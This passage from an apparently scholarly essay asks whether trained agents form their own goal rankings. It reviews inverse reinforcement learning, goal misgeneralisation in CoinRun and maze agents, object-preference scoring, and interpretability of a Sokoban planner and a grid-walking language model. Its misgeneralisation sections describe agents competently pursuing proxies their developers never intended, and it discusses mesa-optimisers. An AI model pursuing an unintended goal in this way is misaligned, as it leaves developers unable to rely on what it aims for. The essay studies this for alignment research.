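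Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The same should be true of rankings. Proving that capability requires a lasting ranking would take a family of tasks in which the instructions leave some choices open and an agent scores well only if it makes those choices according to a consistent ranking. The either-or goals leave a choice open, but the agent settles it by picking the alternative more likely to succeed, and the goal defines what counts as success.

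### Does pursuing any goal require a ranking?

A defender of Soares can reply that an agent can't choose between alternatives without rating their outcomes. In the corridor, a good agent treats a 65% chance of success as better than a 35% chance. If it can do this for any goal, it can rank outcomes relative to any goal, which may seem to be most of what the argument needs.

This correctly describes the agent's choices, but the resulting order of states changes with the goal, as it did for the driver with the map. The theorem covers the goal of being in cell 4 at the next step and also the goal of being anywhere else, so no state ranks above the others across the full set of goals. Christiano's distinction between knowing how to get X and wanting X applies here.

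The order also sometimes ranks histories rather than world states. An agent that crossed the patch six times in ten and one that crossed it eight times can end up in the same cell, but the either-or goal still treats them differently because their histories differ.

It is less clear whether the agent makes a comparison internally. For goals with ten attempts, it would need only a table with eleven entries: step right if k is between 0 and 6, and left if k is between 7 and 10. An observer could infer the probability from this table, although nothing in it rates an outcome. Such a table soon becomes impractical with more goals, and Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). A network of realistic size that handled all of them would have to calculate its answers. Comparing predicted chances of success is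 the obvious way to do that, and I expect the network would do so, but the theorems don't prove it.

So the reply shows that a general agent probably contains machinery that can rate outcomes against almost any description, though not that the agent has a ranking of its own. To give the agent a lasting aim, something only has to keep its goal input fixed on one description. Picking one goal out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, far less than the agent must know about its environment. Capability may therefore make a lasting aim easy to acquire without supplying one.

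### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

People who want to know whether an agent has its own ranking of states usually have to start from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which suggests using it to find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

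Richens and colleagues relate their result to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a world model and behaviour, and their method derives the world model from a goal and behaviour.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why behavior in one environment can't determine an agent's goal. Some of the ambiguity is harmless because, as with utilities, doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change the agent's choices.

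A reward that is the same in every state causes more trouble, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Observation can never rule it out, so an observer can always say that the agent doesn't care about anything and just happened to act this way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a similar problem with definitions of goal-directedness based only on behaviour. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that walks around at random can't be distinguished from one that is trying to get cheese, unless the definition excludes goals that the mouse can't affect.

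The most important ambiguity is between goals that produce the same behavior in one environment but different behavior in another. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x. This behavior is consistent with caring only about x, but also with liking a square called y, though less, and passing through it whenever that doesn't make the journey longer.

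In one maze with the walls moved, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which also shows roughly how much it values y. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, y must be worth at least 0.9^7, or about 48%, of what x is worth. If the agent still chose x when x was 10 steps away and y was 4, y would be worth at most 0.9^6, or about 53%, of what x is worth.

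An experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few to measure how an agent values each state. Amin and Singh find the best state with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states until one is left, and find the worst with a similar procedure. They then measure each remaining state the way one measures a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, by adjusting the odds of a gamble between the best and the worst until the agent's choice changes. Many of these choices fit into one environment, so 1,024 states would take about 10 rounds to find the best, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place every other state to within 1% of the range from worst to best.

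Nayebi's lotteries use the same method in reverse. A choice between a bet and a lottery reveals the agent's probability if the payoff is known, or how much the agent values the outcome if the probabilities are known.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even for the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, over half the full range.

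Other work suggests that observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify a reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random. If two such agents share a reward function but face sufficiently different environments, or discount the future at different rates, then at most one reward function fits both sets of choices, apart from an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a related conclusion and adds that predicting behaviour in new environments doesn't require fully identifying the reward.

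These methods assume that the agent has a fixed reward and are used to identify it, so with a single environment they will nearly always find one that fits, even for an agent with no ranking. Using several environments can reveal that no reward except a constant one explains the agent's choices in all of them. In that case, either the agent doesn't have one fixed ranking of those states or it isn't competent enough to act on it. Checking several environments this way is a more demanding version of the second test.

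### Two models of the same patients

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal can't always predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent has a world model, chooses whatever it expects to score highest on a goal the observer can measure, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. They then derive what this implies about its choices in other environments.

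Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned that A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, and how the results vary with blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level.

The data fit two causal models equally well. In one, A would help 20% of these new patients and B 80%. In the other, A would help 80% and B 40%. An AI with either model would have made the same predictions and choices so far, but in the new group it would prescribe B under the first model and A under the second. Across all the models that fit, the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anything from minus 40 to plus 80 percentage points.

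Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which past behaviour can rule out a choice when the observer knows which variables will change and what values they will take. The condition is easier to meet if those values were common in the original environment, and experience in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the AI learns only that some part of the environment has changed, without learning how, the observer can't rule out any choice, no matter how much past behaviour is on record.

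These theorems concern an agent's beliefs and choices, and take its goal as known. Bellot and colleagues separately discuss the harder case, where the goal is unknown. Suppose the AI cares about its own idea of health instead of the biomarker the doctors measure. Unless the doctors assume something about how the two are related, they can infer nothing about the AI's choices in a new environment. If they know that the AI's idea of health agrees with the biomarker at least 90% of the time when the biomarker looks good, they can bound its preferences again. In the example, the AI's estimate of B's disadvantage could then be as large as 64 points, up from 40.

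This matters for the second test, which looks for a single ordering behind choices in new situations, because an agent with a stable ranking can still make an unexpected choice if it has mistaken beliefs about the new situation. An agent that wants to reach cell 5 but thinks its controls are reversed will press the same button as one that wants to reach cell 1 and understands the controls. A fair test has to make the consequences of each choice obvious to the agent or establish separately what the agent expects them to be.

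The work on goal-conditioned agents suggests a way to do the latter. A researcher could first give an agent many either-or goals and infer from its choices what it expects its actions to do. Richens and colleagues show that a small change to their assumptions makes their method recover the agent's own beliefs instead of the true probabilities. The researcher could then stop assigning goals, watch the agent in several environments, and look for a ranking that explains its behaviour. But an agent trained only with assigned goals may do nothing meaningful without one. Its behaviour would then give no reason to credit it with a ranking of its own, however much it knew about the consequences of its actions.

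## Maze agents that rank objects they were never trained to compare

To see what an agent does when nobody has told it what to aim for, researchers train a small network to reach one object, then put it in a maze with other objects and record where it goes. If its choices among objects it never had to compare fit a single order, training has given it a simple ranking that nobody assigned.

### Coins, keys and a wall that gives way

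These experiments grew out of research on goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

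Another agent was trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which needs a key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A third agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

The CoinRun agent also had a value function, which assigned a far higher value to the end of the level than to anywhere else, whether or not a coin was in view. The value peaked just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it got that far, so its policy didn't follow the value function's ranking of states.

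The CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to go for coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why the standard method can fail without such variety. If only 1% of training mazes distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1% of the maximum score. If training stops once the agent is within 1% of that maximum, the agent may therefore still pursue the substitute. The paper proposes an adversary that keeps picking the mazes where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score.

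Goals can also change during training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability, wherever it was. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. After more training, it went straight to the cheese. The initial behavior was a habit of moving in certain directions, not an aim at a place or an object, and would fail the first of the five tests.

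### A network drawn to cheese and to a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze. Mini and colleagues then placed the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and often headed for the corner in the others. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

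Researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, and eleven of them track the cheese. The 128 channels hold 32,768 numbers in total, and setting just one number in a cheese-tracking channel to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. The researchers also replaced the values in all eleven channels with values from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

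This is good evidence for part of the fourth test, because something inside the network represents a target's location, and changing it changes the route. It doesn't show why the network favours the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, since a false location can change the route without changing what the network favours. Mini and colleagues could weaken the cheese's influence on the route by subtracting the pattern of activity it produced, but this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

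In a statistical follow-up, Peli and Alex, two of Mini's co-authors, tested whether the network's choices fit a simple utility function. If an agent assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts both for delay, its choices should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, but not on the cheese's straight-line distance. The network seemed to favour cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when they controlled for the number of steps. They call this evidence weak, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out that distance didn't make their predictions worse. They were more confident that the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner mattered. They suspect the network is a set of simple rules whose influence depends on the situation, but accept that a more sophisticated utility function might fit.

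### Scores for 24 objects

The cheese network had only two targets, too few to test for a consistent order. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used many more. They trained networks with 4.8 million parameters in 8-by-8 mazes, with walls in about a fifth of the cells and a new layout for every episode. Each maze contained one object, such as a red cross. The agent saw a picture of the maze and could step up, down, left or right. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

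Twelve agents each learned to reach one object, which was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. Copies of each agent then trained in a second stage to reach one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. None of the 108 agents saw two objects in one maze during training, so none had to choose between them.

Brown and Young then tested every agent on pairs of objects drawn from a set of 24, which included some green objects and some in two new shapes. Each agent faced all 276 possible pairs 100 times, for a total of 27,600 episodes.

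To look for a ranking, they gave each object a score s and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Chess ratings use the same formula. If A scores 1.0, B scores 0.2 and C scores −0.5, the agent should choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 67% and A over C 82%. The last figure follows from the other two because the odds multiply. Odds of about 2.2 to 1 and 2.0 to 1 give about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. No set of scores can fit an agent that usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

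For each agent, the researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every pair. In 89.7% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. If an agent's choices in one pair were unrelated to its choices in others, the figure would be about 50%.

That average covers nearly 300 agents, because it includes 190 whose training mazes sometimes contained a second object that gave no reward. It excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to chance, because an agent with no preference between two objects would still show a gap of at least 10 points in more than a third of 100-episode tests.

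### Crosses, colours and earlier goals

Shape generally affected the scores more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly favoured crosses over other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, even though these had earned it no reward for 3 million steps. The order of the stages also mattered if the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to favour red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses.

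Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. In its simplest version, an object's score is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Simulated training then raises the score of the goal object until it reaches a target, T. If the agent learns all features equally fast, and the goal's score before training is v, each of the goal's two features gains

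(T − v) / 2.

Suppose the target T is 1.5 and every feature starts at 0. Training on red crosses raises red and cross to 0.75 each. If the agent learned red diamonds first, red is already worth 0.75, so a red cross starts halfway to the target and each of its features gains only 0.375.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.125 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
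| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

This simple version reproduces much of what the agents did. Diamonds keep their value after training on red crosses, and red becomes more valuable when both goals share it. Reversing the training order matters only when the goals share a feature. Crosses gain less value if red has already gained some, which resembles an effect in animals that psychologists call blocking. An animal that already expects food when it sees a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

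The full version lets some features gain value faster than others and training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 settings once for all 298 agents. With those settings, about two thirds of the value a red cross gains goes to its shape, while slightly more than half of the value a red diamond gains goes to its colour. This matches the agents trained on those objects.

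The method predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that knew only the last training goal managed 77.3% and 71.7%. They also measured the mismatch between the predicted and observed frequencies of all three outcomes (A, B or neither), where 0 would be a perfect match:

| Basis of the prediction | Numbers fitted | Mismatch |
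|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0 | 0.368 |
| Last training goal only | 57 | 0.204 |
| Whole training history | 57 | 0.151 |
| Ten feature values for each agent, from its own choices | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| A separate score for each object and agent, from its own choices | 7,152 | 0.092 |

A version given both goals but not their order had a mismatch of 0.153, almost as low as the full method's. Order therefore affects some agents but explains little of the overall variation. When the researchers fitted the 57 settings only to agents with one training stage, the method's mismatch on two-stage agents was still only 0.185, compared with 0.378 for chance.

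### A ranking or a pull

These agents are evidence against the claim that a ranking appears only if a programmer writes it in. Nobody wrote scores for the 24 objects, and training never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between them. A defender of the selection reading could reply that training favoured approaching objects with certain features, and that the rest of the order follows from resemblance to the goal. That seems right for these agents, but it also means that developers can get a broad ordering by selecting for something much narrower.

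The result also fits poorly with Soares's view, which ties wanting to long tasks. These agents are very weak and can cross their mazes in a few steps. Either an agent needs very little capability to form an ordering, or Soares means a different kind of ordering.

The scores might simply reflect how strongly each colour and shape attracts the agent, without the agent comparing outcomes. Adding up feature values, with ten values per agent, gives 88% of the improvement over equal chances that comes from scoring every object separately. If each object's attraction stays the same whatever else is in the maze, and the stronger attraction usually wins, the choices can't form a cycle, so we would expect simple attractions to produce consistent choices.

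But even if a sum of feature values fits the scores well, the scores may still reflect a genuine ranking. Someone buying a house may add up the value of the garden, the location and the number of bedrooms, and still compare the totals and plan how to get the house they want.

Whichever is right, the scores rank objects, and the question is whether agents rank states of the world. The scores show that an agent tends to reach a red cross before a black ring, but not whether it prefers one arrangement of the maze to another, or how much further it would walk for the cross. The networks see only the current picture and have no memory, so their choices can't depend on earlier events that left no visible trace. This rules out most rankings of histories, but it would also hold for an agent simply attracted to what is in view, so it isn't evidence that the networks rank states.

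The agents do best on the second of the five tests, because one set of scores predicts their choices between pairs of objects that the researchers left out when fitting the scores. They also pass the first test, at least for objects. Agents and objects start in random cells, so a habit of stepping in one direction couldn't consistently favour crosses.

Evidence on the third test is limited. The agents get around walls in new mazes, but they were trained to do that, and nobody has tested whether they would use an unfamiliar means to reach a preferred object. The fourth test remains unresolved because Brown and Young didn't look inside the networks for the ordering. The ten feature values are part of their model of the agents, and nobody has shown that the networks contain anything similar. The fifth test doesn't apply because the agents take no instructions. The nearest equivalent is that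 first-stage goals persisted through a second stage of training, which suggests that an ordering can outlast the rewards that produced it.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that sets the network's initial weights and the random choices during training. They argue that symmetries among the agents' many training histories partly make up for this. Still, the seed can matter a lot. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line.

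A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow appears in both the red and the green parts. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents differed in which part they used to detect the line. Many agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem and others preferred the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So even if training reliably produces an ordering, which objects rank highest may depend partly on chance.

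### Making a cross worth less

Psychologists have asked a similar question about rats. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a typical experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full and watches whether it keeps pressing when the lever no longer delivers anything. The rat should keep pressing only if it does so out of habit rather than to get food.

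*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version of the experiment for AI agents, in which the experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. It warns that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so the experiment also needs interventions on the agent's internals.

Brown and Young's agents can't take this test in its usual form. They can't read a message, and their weights stay fixed after training, so changing the reward would not affect them. An experimenter would have to make the new consequences visible in the maze.

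One possible test uses a switch that makes two objects trade places. The experimenter could first teach an agent how the switch works, using objects that won't appear in the test, and then put a cross behind solid walls and a ring within reach. If the agent's scores reflect a ranking of outcomes, and it scores crosses above rings, it should step on the switch and then collect the cross. It should leave the switch alone when the cross is within reach and the ring is behind the walls. An agent that is merely drawn to crosses would more likely walk up to the wall nearest the cross, or take the ring. An agent that fails the test might only have failed to understand the switch.

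Editing the network's internal activity would help with that problem. If researchers could find the activity that carries the score for red crosses and overwrite it with the activity for black rings, the agent's choices should shift in all 23 pairs that include a red cross and stay the same in the other 253. The agent should still find its way to red crosses when they are the only objects in the maze, even if less eagerly. This would distinguish a change in the ranking from a change in where the network locates the cross, which the edits to the cheese network couldn't do.

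The results might also differ for stronger agents. A commenter on Peli and Alex's analysis thought the cheese network was too weak to reveal much about how smarter agents decide. The commenter predicted that, as performance improves, treating the network as something that looks for cheese will become simpler and more accurate than treating it as a coalition of rules. Brown and Young's results can't test this prediction because all their agents had the same architecture and the same amount of training per stage.

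## A Sokoban network and a grid-walking language model examined from inside

Researchers have looked inside two systems that steer towards a goal: a small network that solves the puzzle Sokoban and a language model that walks across a grid. Nobody has looked inside Brown and Young's maze agents for the source of their preferences. In the Sokoban network, researchers found plans and could change the agent's actions by editing them. It is much less clear whether they also found a ranking of states.

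### A puzzle with irreversible moves

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved. One careless push can ruin a level long before the end, so a good player has to think ahead.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without a programmed planning procedure. Unlike MuZero, their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has no built-in model of the game and no search. It applies the same small calculation at every square of the grid and carries its memory over from one move to the next. The version that later researchers studied runs its three layers three times before each move.

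Guez and colleagues trained the Sokoban network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, with penalties of 1 for each box pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. Because the aim stays the same across different layouts, Soares's argument predicts that the network will both plan and have a lasting goal.

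The network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still at the start of a level, so that it processed the same picture several times before moving, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. In levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box about four steps too early.

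Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. A large enough collection of good habits might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked for plans inside the networks.

### Reading a plan and rewriting it

Their main tool is a probe, a small program trained to read one fact from a network's activity (the numbers the network computes while it runs). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might never use it. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

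Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with a DRC network. One of their probes took the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they weren't simply computing the answer from the board.

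When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows traced routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and then switched to a longer one.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which a box could reach a target by a short route or a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the pattern of activity for "no box will leave this square" along the short route, and the pattern for a push towards the long route at the box's starting square. Edits to the third layer made the agent solve the level by the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for edits based on untrained probes. Similar edits to the agent's walking route succeeded in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for untrained probes.

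Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the activity at a box's square produced the intended push 49.3% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate rose to 82.5%. The gap is partly because edits tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

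Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared. These examples and the recovery from edits are good evidence on the third test, finding a way round obstacles.

Early in a level, the network sometimes gives itself more time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1 in the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. The accuracy of its plan, on a 100-point scale, rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent thus gives up a little reward and avoids mistakes that would lose it far more. But training could have reinforced this habit directly, so it doesn't show that the network compares the lost reward with the benefit.

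### How a plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, went further and traced much of the calculation that produces the plans. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers identified 59 as path channels. One, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box down. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

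A plan develops in four overlapping stages:

1. Paths start at boxes and targets. The network activates squares that a box could move through next, and squares from which a box could reach a target.
2. The paths grow one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The connections that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so paths mostly turn when they can't go straight on. Negative signals stop them at walls and targets.
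3. If a path runs into a dead end, negative activity spreads back along it and weakens it.
4. Where a box could leave a square in two directions, each direction suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one large level, a path growing backward from the target reached a fork, continued straight, then turned and hit a wall. Negative activity then spread back towards the fork, and the path grew along the other branch until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

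A small lead can decide the competition in the last stage. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.52 at some square and "right" has 0.50. In each round, each strength grows by a fifth and then loses 30% of what the other had at the start of the round. After one round the strengths are 0.47 and 0.44. After seven they are 0.41 and 0.07, and in the eighth "right" falls below zero. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions in the real network, both paths stayed active.

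They also checked that the path channels matter for solving levels. They erased these channels' memory by replacing their activity with what the network would compute from a single picture and no earlier experience. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for box and agent movement redirected the agent in 88.1% of cases.

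Their account also let them improve the network. Activity fades as a path gets longer, and a version adapted to larger boards failed on zigzag corridors of 16 by 16 squares or more. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve corridors of up to 25 by 25.

Planning didn't require a large network or much training. The network has 1.3 million parameters, and the competition between directions appeared after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps. Four more networks trained from different random seeds developed the same kinds of path channels. The design probably helped, because repeating one calculation at every square is a natural way to spread a path across a board. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that other designs might learn something different, although Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network without memory.

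### Where a ranking could be

A plan is a sequence of future actions, while a ranking orders the outcomes those actions could bring about. Several parts of the Sokoban network might contain a ranking.

| Part of the network | What it orders | Does it affect moves during play? |
|---|---|---|
| Value output | Situations, by expected future reward | No |
| Strength of activity in the path channels | Directions and path segments | Yes |
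| Connections that start paths at targets | Nothing, but they mark where plans should end | Yes |
| 21 channels without a clear label | Unknown | Sometimes |

Like the corridor agent's value function, the network's value output plays no part in choosing moves after training, though it is the obvious place to look for a ranking of states. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably calculates this value by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network forms a plan first and derives the value from it.

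Their view of how plans compete changed between the two papers. In 2024, they used a probe to look for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the best predicted outcome. In 2025, they argued that the strength of a path's activity works like a value function, because it carries positive and negative information along the path and determines which segments survive. They now call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

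One of their experiments shows that this strength is far from an estimate of reward. They started the network with two half-built paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer path, because its straight-line growth made it arrive with stronger activity. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one. Paths grow one square at a time, so the shorter path normally connects first and the agent appears to prefer short routes. An agent that ranked these plans by reward would choose the shorter path in both cases, because at 0.1 per step, six extra pushes reduce the reward by 0.6.

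The network also handles each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan. The researchers found no single score for the whole board. But solving a level requires some coordination, and the agent sometimes saves steps by leaving one box to work on another and then returning to the first. The researchers can't explain how it decides when to switch. If the network does rank whole boards, the mechanism behind that decision would be a good place to look for the ranking.

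On the fourth test, researchers have found an ordering of paths that they can edit, but not yet an ordering of world states. In Bush and colleagues' successful edits, the box took a different route but still ended up on a target. Editing a ranking of states should change which outcome the network works toward, while leaving its ability to find routes intact.

Sokoban makes this hard to test because nearly every training level has one desired result, with all the boxes on targets. Researchers could build levels in which the agent must trap either one box or two. An agent that ranks boards by how many boxes are on targets should trap only one. If an edit to the network reversed that choice while the agent still found efficient routes, that would be much better evidence that the agent ranks states than anything found so far.

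A defender of Soares could reply that the network already steers towards solved boards, whatever the layout, and that this is all he means by wanting. The network does behave this way, but its aim came from a reward that programmers wrote, while training produced the planning that serves it. The network therefore supports his claim that training can make a system pursue an aim flexibly, but not his further claim that the aim will differ from the one the developers intended. Taufeeque and colleagues did find that the path channels do not reflect the penalty for each step, but they describe this difference as benign.

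### A language model walks to a goal square

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model that reasons in writing before it acts. They showed the model grids made of text symbols, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, giving one move at a time.

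The model chose a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so a habit of moving in one direction can't explain its success. But the goal came from the prompt, so under the fifth test, the model's success at reaching the goal is not evidence that training gave it a ranking of its own.

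Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason. A probe used this activity to identify what was in each square with about 70% accuracy. A simpler, linear probe was 39% accurate on grids where the first probe was 76% accurate. The first probe located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

This is limited evidence that the model has a goal. The prompt describes the whole grid, so decoding the goal's position mainly shows that the model has encoded the description. The probe can also recover some of the walls, so the model can encode a position without aiming to reach it.

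Mistaken beliefs about the grid may explain some of the model's errors. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been best moves if the decoded map had been accurate. But in an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so a move made for some other reason could often be a best move on the decoded map too. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded map.

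The plans that probes could read from the language model were far shorter than the 50-step plans in the Sokoban network. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time. Before it reasoned, a probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

Attempts to edit the model's activity were also less successful. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. They copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers at once always did.

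Replacing every layer's activity for the words that describe the grid is almost the same as showing the model another grid, so the result confirms that the model uses the description but doesn't identify where it represents the goal. On the fourth test, the researchers could read the goal's position but couldn't change the model's choice with a targeted edit. This doesn't rule out such a representation, since the relevant information may be spread across many layers.

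### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues also added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Only about one move in 36 was a mistake, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance.

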